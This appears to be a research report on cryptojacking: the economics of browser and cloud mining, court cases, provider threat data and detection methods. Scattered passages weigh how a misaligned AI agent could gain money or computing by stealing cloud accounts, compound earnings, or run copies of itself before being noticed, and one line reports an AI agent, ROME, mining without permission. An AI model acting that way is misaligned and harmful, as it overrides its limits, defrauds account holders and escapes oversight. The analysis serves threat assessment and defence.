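| Musch and colleagues | 1,939 | model based on visits | $5.80 a day for an average site |

The differences between the two models' assumptions nearly cancel out. Musch's team assumed a faster processor, at 80 hashes a second, but deducted Coinhive's 30% share, which Hong's team did not. Much of the gap comes from traffic, since Hong's sites had nearly three times as many visitor-hours in total. The rest comes from an inconsistency in Hong's figures. Hong's team also estimated that mining used 278,000 kilowatt-hours of visitors' electricity a day, assuming 32.5 watts per visitor, which implies about 8.6 million visitor-hours a day. At the speed, difficulty and reward the team used, those hours would earn around $30,000 a day, half the published figure.

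Observable payments were smaller still. Musch and colleagues found 36 wallets in the traffic of mining sites, queried the pools about them, and could trace only about $15,000 worth of coins. But most sites used Coinhive accounts, whose balances outsiders could not look up. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil considered estimates for browser mining unreliable in general because they depend on guesses about visitors, time and hardware. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil took their own figures from the pools' payment records.

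Holz and colleagues had better information about visitors because they recorded what people's browsers connected to. In March 2018 they scanned 265 million domains and found mining scripts on 41,359. They then searched 30 days of traffic from North American university and research networks. Among 8 billion connections, they found only 4,202 connections to 441 of those domains, which meant that most mining sites had almost no visitors.

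Among users of a browser extension that the same team monitored, the median visit to a mining site lasted only 30 seconds. The average could still be the three minutes that Musch's team used, because a tenth of the visits lasted more than 16 minutes, and those alone bring the average to at least 1.6 minutes. A small number of long visits therefore produced most of the coins. Long visits would be expected on sites with films, pornography or pirated games, and nearly half of Hong's mining sites were in the entertainment, adult or games categories.

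The team also found that on a large European mobile network, all 56 active phones of one cheap model connected to mining sites, as did 136 of 164 phones of another. The researchers suspected that apps installed without the owners' permission were opening the pages in the background. That would let the sites use the phones' computing power without having to attract visitors.

### Advertising paid better

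Nearly every comparison found that a site would earn more by showing its visitors advertisements than by mining on their computers. Papadopoulos and colleagues imagined a site with 100,000 one-minute visits a month. With three advertisements a page, at $1 per thousand views, it would earn $300. Mining at 300 hashes a second, the speed of a powerful desktop, would earn about $54 at Coinhive's rate in early 2018, so advertising would earn 5.5 times as much. At 50 hashes a second, mining would earn $9.

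Advertisements pay per view and mining pays per second, so mining can match advertising if visitors stay long enough. By the same calculation, that took 5.3 minutes on the powerful desktop and 33.1 minutes on the slow machine. Musch and colleagues estimated that even Pornhub, a pornographic video site with 81 million daily visitors who stayed ten minutes on average, could mine only about $50,000 worth of Monero a day, against $81,000 from advertising. They counted one advertisement per visitor, and with the three that Papadopoulos and colleagues assumed, advertising would have brought in $243,000.

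Eskandari and colleagues thought that the operator of the 11,000 unused domains might have made ten to a hundred times as much from advertisements. Unlike advertising, mining also earns each site about half as much when a visitor has two mining sites open, because the sites share one processor.

Mining still made sense for people who couldn't earn money from advertising. Eskandari and colleagues mention site owners whom the usual advertising platforms had blocked. A hacker who slips a script into somebody else's page is in a similar position, since an advertising network would normally pay the page's owner. A misaligned agent without an approved advertising account would accept mining's lower income for the same reason.

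### What it cost the visitors

In the spring of 2018, Monero mining on ordinary computers earned about as much as its electricity cost. The 278,000 kilowatt-hours in Hong's estimate would cost $27,800 a day at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the price Huang used. Dividing that by the recalculated income of $30,000 gives a cost ratio of about 0.9.

A separate calculation gives nearly the same answer. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a desktop's power use and found that a mining page drew about 36 watts more than a page with advertisements, which adds 0.36 cents an hour in electricity. At the speed, payout and price that Musch and colleagues used, an hour of mining earned 0.37 cents after Coinhive's fee. Both calculations count only electricity as a cost to the visitor. The mining page also slowed other programs to about half their normal speed, and visitors on mobile connections had to pay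 for data, which cost roughly half of what the site earned.

The ratio was much better for thieves than the ratios Huang found for Bitcoin botnets. Even so, an agent that owned its computers could have mined just about enough to pay for the electricity, but not for the machines. That balance did not last, because the price of Monero soon fell.

### After Coinhive closed

Coinhive shut down on 8 March 2019. In its farewell notice, it said the service "isn't economically viable anymore" (quoted in Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues, 2020, *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*). Monero had lost as much as 85% of its value within a year. Coinhive also blamed that month's change to Monero's algorithm, the same change that interrupted the malware campaigns.

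About eight months later, Varlioglu and colleagues ran CMTracker again on Hong's 2,770 sites. Only 24 were still mining. The researchers also examined 500 of the sites by hand:

- 344 had removed their mining scripts;
- 92 had gone offline;
- 58 were still trying to reach Coinhive's dead servers;
- 6 were running a different miner.

Coinhive's closure cannot explain all of this fall. In 2018, while Coinhive was thriving, Hong and colleagues monitored 1,000 of their mining sites for 15 days, and about a third had stopped mining or disappeared by the end. Few of the original sites would still have been mining after a year and a half, even if Coinhive had stayed open. A fair test would have scanned the web again. Varlioglu and colleagues partly did this by searching for the eight scripts used by the 24 sites that were still mining, and found them on 632 sites. That count excludes any site using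 a script the researchers did not already know.

Recent publications add little to these counts. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (2025) describes a steep drop after Coinhive closed, followed by a move to other mining services, but relies on earlier work for this. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, cites a study in which over half of the surveyed sites still hosted mining scripts such as Coinhive's. Coinhive scripts have had no server to connect to since 2019, so finding one on a page is not evidence of mining.

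Malware installed on the machine had the advantage over mining in web pages in the long run. It keeps mining after the user closes the browser, and *CryptoCatch* (2026) describes it as reaching further and running for longer.

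## 2018–2026: Mining on stolen cloud accounts

A mining program hidden on an office computer can use only that computer. A cloud account lets its holder rent new machines within minutes and pay for them later, so a thief with one stolen credential can mine on hundreds of processors. The account holder may find out only from the bill.

### One password, many machines

Tesla was the first well-known victim. In February 2018 RedLock, a cloud security company, reported that intruders had found one of Tesla's administration consoles on the internet with no password. The console controlled Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and the intruders used it to mine on computers that Tesla rented from Amazon. The console also gave them access to credentials for Tesla's Amazon account.

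Companies often have trouble monitoring all the cloud machines they rent. According to Trend Micro, staff can deploy machines so quickly that the security team cannot see them all, and many machines stay online longer than needed.

Some thieves take over an existing account, and its holder gets the bill. Others open a new account under a false or stolen identity and leave the cloud provider with an unpaid bill. The two largest convictions below are for the second kind of theft, which takes cloud computing but not, strictly speaking, cloud credentials.

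### The court cases

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, mined cryptocurrency at the expense of Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. According to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022), Ho got the card details of 70 people through a dark-web forum. He used Merrill's details to open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and charged about $5.2 million of computing to Merrill's card between November 2017 and January 2018. He bought another $250,000 worth from Google.

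Ho persuaded AWS to wait for payment of a $1.8 million bill, and the company continued to supply him. The US indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, alleged that he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. A large bill exposes a theft only if the recipient knows roughly what it should have been, and the indictment also alleged that the game developer's own financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud.

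Ho pleaded guilty in Singapore to charges that also included drug offences, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in June 2022. He had mined about 1,470 Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and sold 203 of them for about 350,000 Singapore dollars. The cloud companies refunded Merrill and so bore the loss.

Charles Parks, of Omaha, Nebraska, ran a similar scheme from January to August 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he registered accounts with two cloud providers under various names and companies. He obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mined nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin, Monero and other currencies. The indictment valued the coins at over $970,000, according to SecurityWeek. He told one provider that he was building a training company for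 10,000 students, and he deflected questions about odd usage and unpaid balances.

He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

In a YouTube video from 2022, Parks boasted that he had spent ten days creating a "crypto script" and had not worked for the rest of the year. If that is roughly true, one person could run mining on this scale in 2021 with very little labour, so an AI agent would save a thief less work here than in most crimes. Parks did have to keep answering the providers' questions, and an agent that writes convincing business emails might do that as well as he did.

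The Ukrainian case rests on allegations. According to the European Union's police agency, Europol (2024), police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on 9 January 2024, a year after a cloud provider reported compromised customer accounts. Investigators believed he had mined over $2 million, while OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) reported nearly $2 million over two years. According to Constantinescu's *Cryptojacking Mastermind Accused of Illegally Mining Over $2 Million Arrested in Ukraine* (2024), he allegedly used hacked accounts to create a million virtual servers. That comes to about $2 per server, so most of them probably ran only briefly.

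Prosecutors can take years to bring such cases to court. Kapko (2026), in *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*, reports that a Canadian, Ryan Roach, appeared in a New York court in November 2026 over alleged mining between 2016 and 2019. The charges concern at least four American universities and at least one supercomputer, not cloud accounts, and officials did not say how much he and an alleged accomplice had earned. Because of such delays, the best-documented thefts tend to be old, and their earnings depended on coin prices and mining rules that may no longer apply.

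### What each stolen dollar cost

The table separates the convictions, the police allegation, and an estimate by Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software. Sysdig studied TeamTNT, a hacker or small group that has attacked cloud servers since 2019.

| Case | Victims' cost | Thief's earnings | Cost ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–2018 | about $5.4 million | 1,470 Ether, worth about $1.8 million | about 3 | conviction; value of the coins calculated here |
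| Parks, 2021 | over $3.5 million | over $970,000 | about 3.6 | conviction; earnings from the indictment |
| Ukrainian suspect, to January 2024 | no total published | about $2 million | unknown | allegation |
| TeamTNT, to 2022 | $430,000 | $8,100 | 53 | security company's estimate |

Ho's ratio depends on the value assigned to the coins he kept. The table values all 1,470 coins at about $1,240 each, the average price he received for the 203 he sold. Counting only the money he received from sales raises the ratio to about 21.

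The victims' costs in both convictions are the prices the providers charged. A provider that writes off a bill loses less, because its only costs are electricity, hardware wear and any sales it had to turn away. Both ratios would be lower if they were calculated from those costs.

Sysdig's figure is of a different kind. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, explains how the company worked it out:

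1. The researchers collected TeamTNT's known malware and found ten Monero wallets in it.
2. They traced about 40 XMR in payments to those wallets, worth about $8,100 at the price of around April 2022.
3. They mined on various kinds of machine rented from AWS and found that one XMR cost about $11,000 in rent, the median across the configurations they tried.
4. They multiplied this cost by the number of coins, which gave a bill of about $430,000.

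The ratio of 53 doesn't depend on how many coins TeamTNT mined. It is $11,000 divided by the price of one XMR, then a little over $200. It measures how unprofitable it would have been to mine Monero on machines rented from AWS in the spring of 2022, and none of the $430,000 comes from a victim's bill.

Victims' actual bills may have been much smaller than the estimate. According to Lang, TeamTNT mainly broke into servers that victims were already running. A rented machine usually costs the same per hour whether its processor is busy or idle, so these victims lost performance but may have seen no change in their bills. The estimate fits better where a thief uses a credential to start new machines. Sysdig believed TeamTNT would want to do this, but did not count such cases separately. However, Lang thought the group's true impact was probably far higher than the traced payments showed, because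 it likely had other wallets that the researchers could not find.

*2023 Global Cloud Threat Report* (Clark, 2023) cites the earlier research as showing that cryptojacking costs victims $53 for every $1 the attacker makes, but doesn't mention the coin, the date or the type of machine. The ratio depends on all three. For example, one XMR cost $446.54 after its fall in November 2026. At that price, the same $11,000 of machine time would give a ratio of about 25 if it still produced one coin.

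Ho and Parks probably did so much better than TeamTNT because they mined during booms in the price of cryptocurrency and chose Ether, which suited graphics processors. Lang notes that mining on graphics processors would have been more lucrative, but that most cloud machines don't have them.

Estimates of the damage depend heavily on the ratio used. If the Ukrainian suspect did mine $2 million, the cloud bills would come to about $7 million at Parks's ratio and $106 million at Sysdig's.

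The ratio matters as much for a resource loop. Suppose an agent stole $3.5 million of computing, as Parks did, and repeatedly spent all its mining earnings on renting more machines at the same price to mine again. It could buy about $1.35 million of computing in total at a ratio of 3.6, but only about $67,000 at a ratio of 53.

An agent that wanted computing power could run its own programs on the stolen machines instead of mining. It could then use all $3.5 million worth of computing, but only until the providers closed the accounts. Mining would produce coins worth less than a third of that, but the agent could keep them after losing the machines. Whether mining is worthwhile depends on how soon the agent expects somebody to notice.

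### What intruders did with Google's customers' machines

Court cases show what a few thieves earned but not how common this kind of theft is. Google's Threat Horizons reports, which have covered attacks against cloud customers since 2021, are the longest public series on that question.

The first, Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021), looked at 50 recently compromised machines. Intruders had used 86% of them for mining, 10% to scan the internet for other vulnerable systems, and 8% to attack other targets. The figures total more than 100% because some machines served several purposes. Data theft did not appear to be the aim.

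Later editions counted intrusions by purpose. Mining was the motive for nearly 59% of them in the first half of 2024, down from 65% in the second half of 2023, according to Google figures quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 10 Is Out* (2024). Enzoic's *Google Threat Horizon Analysis* reports that the next most common activity in early 2024, at about 24%, was trying to move from the first machine into the rest of the victim's systems.

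| Period | What the figures cover | Mining's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 compromised machines, by use | 86% |
| July–December 2023 | intrusions, by motive | 65% |
| January–June 2024 | intrusions, by motive | nearly 59% |
| July–December 2025 | investigations by Mandiant, by objective | not among the objectives described |

The last row comes from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), whose figures on intruders' objectives draw on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's investigation and response business. Intruders went after data in 73% of Mandiant's cloud cases. In 45% of all cases they had taken data but not attempted extortion by the time Mandiant arrived, and another 28% showed signs of extortion. Email fraud accounted for 10% of cases and ransomware for 3%. The objectives the report describes add up to 96%, so mining can have been the main objective in very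 few of these cases.

The two sources are too different to show that mining fell from 86% of intrusions to almost nothing. Mandiant's cases cover other companies' clouds and online software as well as Google's, and organisations are more likely to call in outside investigators over stolen customer records than over an inflated bill. Someone who finds a miner on a forgotten test machine will usually just delete the machine.

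The earlier decline is more believable, though still uncertain. Even if the 50 machines in the 2021 report were a random sample, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 74% to 93% around the 86% figure. The late 2023 figure of 65% lies outside that range, but it is a share of intrusions rather than machines, and a single intrusion can involve many machines. Only the 2023 and 2024 figures use the same measure, and they differ by six percentage points.

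Google's samples may be too small for a six-point fall to mean much. The H1 2026 edition warns that its data on how intruders got in cover only a subset of observed activity and may not represent all customers. Its percentages for the first half of 2025 exactly match a sample of 34 incidents, including 16 through weak or missing credentials, 10 through misconfigured systems, 4 through exposed control interfaces and 1 through vulnerable software. Those for the second half closely fit 81 incidents. If the 2023 and 2024 samples were of similar size, the fall from 65% to 59% could easily be chance.

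Mining's share could also fall while the amount of mining stayed constant or grew, if data theft grew faster. In late 2025 miners were still breaking in, according to the same Google report, through flaws in two pieces of third-party software. One of those flaws had only just become public.

How attackers got in did change sharply, at least in these samples. Weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of break-ins to Google Cloud in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, while vulnerable software went from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google suggests that its improved protections may have closed the easier routes. A single heavily exploited flaw can also shift a sample of this size a lot, and Google dates the most prominent one, in a popular tool for building websites, to this period. Earlier figures were also erratic. Compromised interfaces made up 17.1% of incidents in Google Cloud's *Threat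 Horizons* for the second half of 2024 and 4.9% a year later.

### From break-in to mining

Intruders had automated much of the process by 2021. In 58% of the mining cases in Google's first report, the mining software arrived on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in, according to SC Media's *Vast majority of compromised Google Cloud Platform instances executed by cryptominers*. Google concluded that scripts had done this without human intervention.

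That figure covers a download to a machine that was already running. A thief with a stolen credential must first find out what the account is allowed to rent and then start the machines, which takes only slightly longer. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and used valid credentials with broad permissions, stolen from multiple customers. Miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder's first access.

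The intruder also used scripts to work at a scale no thief could manage by hand. The scripts created 14 groups of machines, each meant to start with 20 and grow to as many as 999. The total would be 280 machines at the start and nearly 14,000 at the maximum, although every AWS account has limits on how much it can rent. The scripts then rented more machines directly to use up the rest of the limit. In some attacks, they also set up more than 50 clusters for a second type of computing service. AWS found the campaign with its own monitoring tools and did not say how much the intruder earned or what the customers owed.

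Ten minutes is far shorter than a billing period. A customer who relies on the monthly statement could be charged for weeks of rented computing at this scale before finding out, so the real protection would be the limit on the account. Ho and Parks both persuaded providers to raise the limits on their accounts.

The AWS and Google timings don't include the time between a credential leaking and a thief first using it, which can be years. In a Mandiant case from late 2025, an intruder got in with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022 during a security incident at a password management company. The case did not involve mining, but it shows that a stolen key can keep working for about three years if nobody replaces it.

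Software flaws are disclosed on a public date, which gives defenders a clearer starting point. Google observed several groups installing Monero miners within about 48 hours after the website tool's flaw was disclosed, and says the time from disclosure to mass exploitation has shrunk from weeks to days. It advises putting temporary protection in place within 24 hours and a full repair within 72, so a customer who met only the second deadline could already have been hosting a miner for a day.

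An AI agent would earn little more by beating 22 seconds or ten minutes, since a miner that starts nine minutes sooner gains only nine minutes' worth of coins. A faster start might help more against rival thieves looking for the same open machines, but an agent's larger advantage would be in finding credentials and new flaws.

### After Ethereum stopped paying miners

Ho and Parks both mined Ether, which has been impossible since 15 September 2022. On that day Ethereum's developers replaced proof of work, which rewarded calculating speed, with proof of stake. Under proof of stake, the network chooses who adds the next block from among people who have locked up coins as a deposit.

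As a result, graphics processors lost their best-paying work. Ethereum had been issuing about 13,000 new coins a day to miners. At the roughly $1,240 Ho averaged per coin, those would be worth about $16 million a day, more than 80 times the most that all Monero miners together could earn from new coins at the November 2026 price.

Miners could move their graphics processors to smaller currencies, but more miners then had to share roughly the same daily supply of coins. Monero was no substitute because it favours ordinary processors. Stolen graphics processors lost much of their value for mining, as infected office computers had when specialised chips took over Bitcoin.

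A thief would still accept earning a few cents an hour from a machine that costs the account holder several dollars an hour. In the AWS campaign of 2025, three years after Ethereum ended mining, the intruder tried to rent machines with graphics processors and AI chips as well as ordinary ones. These machines are among the most expensive in the cloud, so mining on them now would tend to push the cost ratio well above the 3 or 4 in the two convictions and use up an account's spending limit sooner.

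Graphics processors became more valuable outside mining over the same years because they also train and run AI models. Thieves responded by stealing access to the models themselves. A misaligned agent that took over a cloud account with many graphics processors would have even less reason than a human thief to mine with them, since it could use them to run more copies of itself.

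## 2013–2026: Which warning signs caught hidden miners

A hidden miner has to keep calculating, and it earns money only if its results reach someone who pays for them. Both activities leave measurable traces, called detection signatures. Miners are still hard to spot because, as Tekiner and colleagues explain, security software mostly checks for harm, such as stolen data or a hijacked machine, while a miner only uses the processor and sends out short numerical results. It therefore looks like any other program that uses the processor heavily.

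### Known programs and addresses

The oldest approach is to check for matches against a list of known mining programs and pool addresses. It suits mining because many criminals use the same few free programs and nearly every miner has to contact a pool, either directly or through a server that relays its work. Huang's team found Bitcoin botnets through their connections to pools.

Blocklists miss miners that nobody has reported yet. In 2018, Musch and colleagues checked three popular blocklists against the 2,506 sites where they had found mining scripts. The best list matched 56% of the sites, and the other two matched 41% and 42%. The lists also each matched 87 to 197 sites that the researchers had not counted, partly because some sites still had old copies of Coinhive's script that no longer worked.

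In *MineSweeper*, a study from the same year, Konoth, Vineti and colleagues rechecked 1,735 sites they had caught mining two months earlier. A tool that relied on a list found 272 of them still mining. The researchers' own detector found the same 272 and another 513.

More recent results look even worse. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* tested five browser extensions on 373 sites with live mining scripts. The best extension blocked 101 of them, or 27%. Two others blocked six and five, and the remaining two blocked none, including AdGuard, which has millions of users.

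The test may have understated how well the extensions worked. It checked whether each page loaded or an alert appeared, so an extension that removed the mining script and let the rest of the page load could have counted as a failure. The test also relied on the researcher's own detector to decide which sites were mining. Any site the detector wrongly labeled as mining would have counted against all five extensions.

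### Traffic between miner and pool

A miner and its pool exchange messages in a recognisable pattern. Konoth and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The miner identifies itself and logs in, the pool sets a difficulty to suit the machine and sends a job, and the miner returns each result that counts as a share. The pool has to send a new job whenever the network adds a block, which in Monero happens about every two minutes. The connection therefore carries small messages for hours, unlike streaming a film or downloading a file.

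The standard messages are plain text, so anyone who can read the traffic can search it for the pool's commands. Konoth and colleagues recognised such commands in the traffic of 1,008 of the 1,735 mining sites they studied, or 58%.

Other detectors ignore the content of the messages and learn their sizes and timing. Sermchaiwong (2025), in *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining*, reviews several of these detectors and finds that they have good reported results, but that each works only on the type of pool traffic it learned from. Pools and miners can change how they communicate much more easily than they can change a currency's hash function. The great advantage of watching traffic is that a company can cover thousands of machines from one point on its network without installing anything on them.

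### Sustained processor load

A miner's income depends on how many hashes it computes, so it loses money whenever it is idle. *STRIKE* lists unusual processor activity, especially on a machine that should be idle, as a common sign of hidden mining. Mining stands out in a web page because most pages do almost nothing once they have loaded. Musch and colleagues measured the busiest function on each of a million sites and found that it used 0.2% of the processor on average.

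Processor load is easy to measure but doesn't reliably identify miners by itself. Games, video editing and scientific software also keep a processor busy, and some miners use less of it than others. A rule that flagged any page using at least half of the processor would have missed 11% of the mining sites that Konoth and colleagues found.

*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter rule on malware from cloud servers. The rule flagged any program that used more than 10% of the processor, but caught only about 74% of the samples from one group of miners and 68% from another.

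Miners have adapted to lists, traffic monitoring and load limits, so researchers have looked for traces that a miner cannot remove without slowing itself down.

### The mix of instructions in web code

Most web miners use WebAssembly, the format in which browsers run compiled code. They repeatedly compute a hash function, which scrambles data by repeating a few simple operations, such as shifting a row of bits sideways or comparing two rows bit by bit. Code with long loops of these operations is therefore likely to be computing hashes.

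MineSweeper looked for this pattern without running the code. Monero's hash function at the time, CryptoNight, used five well-known cryptographic functions. The detector counted the scrambling operations in each part of a program and compared the counts with fingerprints of the five. A second, more general test flagged any program with enough scrambling operations inside loops.

To test the detector MineSweeper, Konoth and colleagues collected 748 WebAssembly programs from popular sites in April 2018. Only 40 were distinct, because many sites used the same mining services. Of these, 36 were miners and four were harmless: a magazine reader, a video player and two small programming libraries. MineSweeper caught all 36 miners and raised no false alarms.

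Four harmless programs are far too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all harmless programs would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none of the four. Konoth and colleagues acknowledged this problem but could not fix it, because few sites then used WebAssembly for anything except mining.

Seven years later, Sermchaiwong ran MineSweeper on 29 ordinary web applications, including games, video players and drawing tools. It flagged 28 of them (97%) as miners, a slightly higher rate than for real miners, of which it flagged 34 of 36 (94%). Graphics, sound and compression programs shift and compare bits as miners do, and by 2025 many such programs ran in WebAssembly.

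Sermchaiwong's own detector examines how the operations connect, not just how many there are. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the program and records three kinds of scrambling operation, noting which results feed into which later operations. This produces a diagram of points joined by arrows.
2. It merges parts of the diagram that repeat. Mining repeats the same calculation endlessly, so a diagram of more than a thousand points may shrink to a dozen.
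3. It picks 500 random fragments of a known miner's diagram, each with five arrows, and calculates what share of them also appear in the suspect program's diagram.
4. It flags the program if the share reaches 65% for any known miner.

The detector caught 29 of 30 miners that Sermchaiwong had disguised with standard tools. MINOS, an earlier detector that classifies programs from pictures of their code, caught 16 of the same 30. But the newer detector nearly flagged a harmless program that calculates factorials, which scored 63.9% against one of the miners, just below the cut-off Sermchaiwong had set by experiment. It also has to record a program's operations as they happen, which is much more work than checking a list.

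### Counters inside the processor

Modern processors have counters that track small internal events, such as finding needed data in fast memory or wrongly predicting the next instruction. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) notes that these counters sit in dedicated circuits on the chip, so reading them takes little computing power and attackers can't easily falsify them.

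Mining shows up in the counters because it repeats one calculation millions of times, so the events that calculation causes outnumber all others. CryptoNight, for example, uses memory constantly. Konoth and colleagues found that web miners read from the processor's fastest memory about 15 times as often as WebAssembly games did.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, tested the idea on two laptops. They compared the mining of 11 cryptocurrencies with different hash functions to 11 demanding ordinary tasks, including video encoding, a game, a Skype call, a molecular simulation and a machine-learning program. They recorded every program 50 times on each laptop, giving 550 mining and 550 ordinary recordings per laptop. Each 30-second recording captured 28 kinds of event ten times a second.

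The researchers trained a classifier on 90% of the recordings, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. The best version made no mistakes on one laptop and was 99.9% accurate on the other. Five seconds of data worked nearly as well as 30. A classifier trained on one Bitcoin mining program also recognised two others at least 99.7% of the time, which supports the idea that the trace comes from the hash function and not from a particular program.

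The trace differed between processor models, however. A classifier trained on one laptop worked on a second machine with the same processor but not on a laptop with a different one. Similarly, one of the four memory measurements used by Konoth and colleagues pointed to miners on one computer and to a game on another. A company would have to collect examples for each processor model it used, which Gangwal and colleagues accept would be laborious.

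### Why most alerts can be wrong

Gangwal and colleagues tested equal numbers of mining and ordinary recordings. On real networks, miners are rare, which changes what an alert means even if the detector performs just as well. The share of alerts that are right is:

**(share mining × detection rate) ÷ (share mining × detection rate + share not mining × false-alarm rate)**

Suppose a company has 100,000 machines and 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, are mining. A detector that catches 99% of miners and wrongly flags 1% of other machines will catch 99 miners and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900 machines. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, will be correct.

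The following table shows the share of alerts that would be right for a detector that always catches 99% of miners.

| Machines that are mining | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many laboratory tests | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change any figure in the table. Yet a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is very hard to demonstrate, because doing so takes tens of thousands of harmless examples. Even if Gangwal and colleagues' tests are independent, zero false alarms on 550 ordinary recordings can't rule out a rate of about 0.5%.

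A detector that runs continuously can also raise many false alarms, even if each check is rarely wrong. If it checked a computer every five seconds, it would make 17,280 checks a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would produce about 17 false alarms a day on that computer.

The web survey by Musch and colleagues shows the same effect with real figures. Their quick first check flagged 4,627 of a million sites. Longer observation confirmed active mining on 1,939 of them, so 42% of the first alerts were right. The quick check wrongly flagged only 0.27% of the sites that were not actively mining, but there were nearly a million of those. The researchers sensibly used the quick check to narrow the search and the longer observation to confirm mining.

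### Watching cloud machines

CryptoGuard uses the same two-stage approach on cloud servers. It watches system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or let another program use the processor. Different families of miner make these requests in characteristic proportions. The first stage keeps an approximate count of requests for the whole machine, which takes little memory. If the counts look suspicious, the second stage examines each program's recent sequence of requests to find the miner.

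Park and colleagues tested CryptoGuard on 123 real miners that criminals had used against cloud servers, and on five common server programs under heavy artificial load. In the first stage, the better of their two main classifiers flagged 95% of the recordings with a miner and 2.4% of those without. Collecting the data and running both stages took about 85 seconds.

If 10 of a company's 10,000 machines were mining, the first stage would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 240 others. At its best setting, the second stage wrongly flagged only 0.6% of the recordings of ordinary programs. If each machine ran five ordinary programs and the two stages' errors were unrelated, about nine real miners and seven false alarms would remain, few enough to check in a morning. In practice, an ordinary program that triggers the first stage may well trigger the second too, which would leave more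 false alarms.

Another reason the published rates are probably optimistic is that the researchers trained the first stage on the first 168 seconds of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last 90. The test therefore measures how well CryptoGuard recognises programs it has already seen, not how well it would handle a new miner or a new kind of harmless software. None of the five ordinary programs was for scientific computing or AI.

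Monitoring every request also takes processor time. CryptoGuard raised an idle machine's processor use by only 0.06 percentage points, but busy server programs used about 11% more processor time while it was running. That extra use might cost a large cloud customer more than occasional mining would.

Detectors like this one run on the machine they protect, where an intruder with full control may be able to interfere with them. Cloud providers can monitor from outside that machine. A rented cloud computer is normally a virtual machine, one of several simulated computers that share a physical one, and the provider controls the hypervisor, the software layer beneath them. Konoth and colleagues describe MineGuard, a tool that recognises mining by reading processor counters from the hypervisor.

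In 2022, Google introduced Virtual Machine Threat Detection, which scans the memory of customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor for signs of mining software. It can catch a miner whose file is no longer on the disk, because a program has to be in memory while it runs. The scan needs no software inside the virtual machine, but like a blocking list, it works only if somebody has already described what to look for.

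### Bills and requests for more machines

A victim can notice mining from a bill without knowing how mining works. The more the computing costs relative to the coins it produces, the larger the increase in the bill. Mining $1,000 worth of coins would add $3,600 at the ratio in the Parks case, but $53,000 at Sysdig's estimate for Monero in 2022. The least profitable mining is therefore the easiest to notice on a bill, if the thief has rented new machines.

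The signal is much weaker at home. Based on the measurements in Symantec's ZeroAccess test, mining around the clock would have added about $9 a month to each owner's electricity bill, an increase that is easy to attribute to cold weather or a new appliance.

Bills also arrive late, but a request to raise an account's spending limit comes before the thief can rent the additional machines. Thieves who mine make such requests because twice as many machines earn roughly twice as many coins, so they have little reason to stop at a modest number. An unusual request only helps catch them if someone checks the explanation for it. Cloud providers had this chance to stop Ho and Parks but raised their limits anyway.

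### What exposed real cases

The traces that exposed real miners were often much simpler than those in the laboratory.

| Case | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Italian bank | a security company noticed unusual data going to a known botnet |
| US Department of Defense | a participant in a bug-bounty challenge, which pays outsiders to find flaws, came across the miner |
| Tesla, 2018 | a security company found a console with no password |
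| Ukrainian suspect | a cloud provider noticed compromised customer accounts |
| AWS customers, 2025 | the provider's own monitoring tools |

Tekiner and colleagues report the first two cases and add that the miner at the Department of Defense had earned 35.4 XMR. A firewall also flagged ROME, an AI agent that began mining without permission.

In several of these cases, investigators first noticed an open console, a stolen account or a suspicious connection, and found the mining when they looked further. The same clues would have been just as useful for catching an intruder who was doing something else with the machines.

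Public cases are a biased sample because they exclude miners that nobody noticed. Cases discovered late suggest how long other miners may last. Park and colleagues mention WatchDog, a miner that ran undetected on cloud machines for two years, although their own detector recognises it in less than 90 seconds. Gangwal and colleagues observe that victims often discover mining only after the damage is done.

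Most victims had nothing like the best detectors installed, which explains more of the delay than the accuracy of those detectors does. Of the 42 studies that Tekiner and colleagues reviewed, 27 proposed ways to detect or prevent mining, but most of those did not report whether their method worked live or only on stored data, or how much it slowed the user's machine. According to *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection*, many of the best prototypes are hard to find or unavailable.

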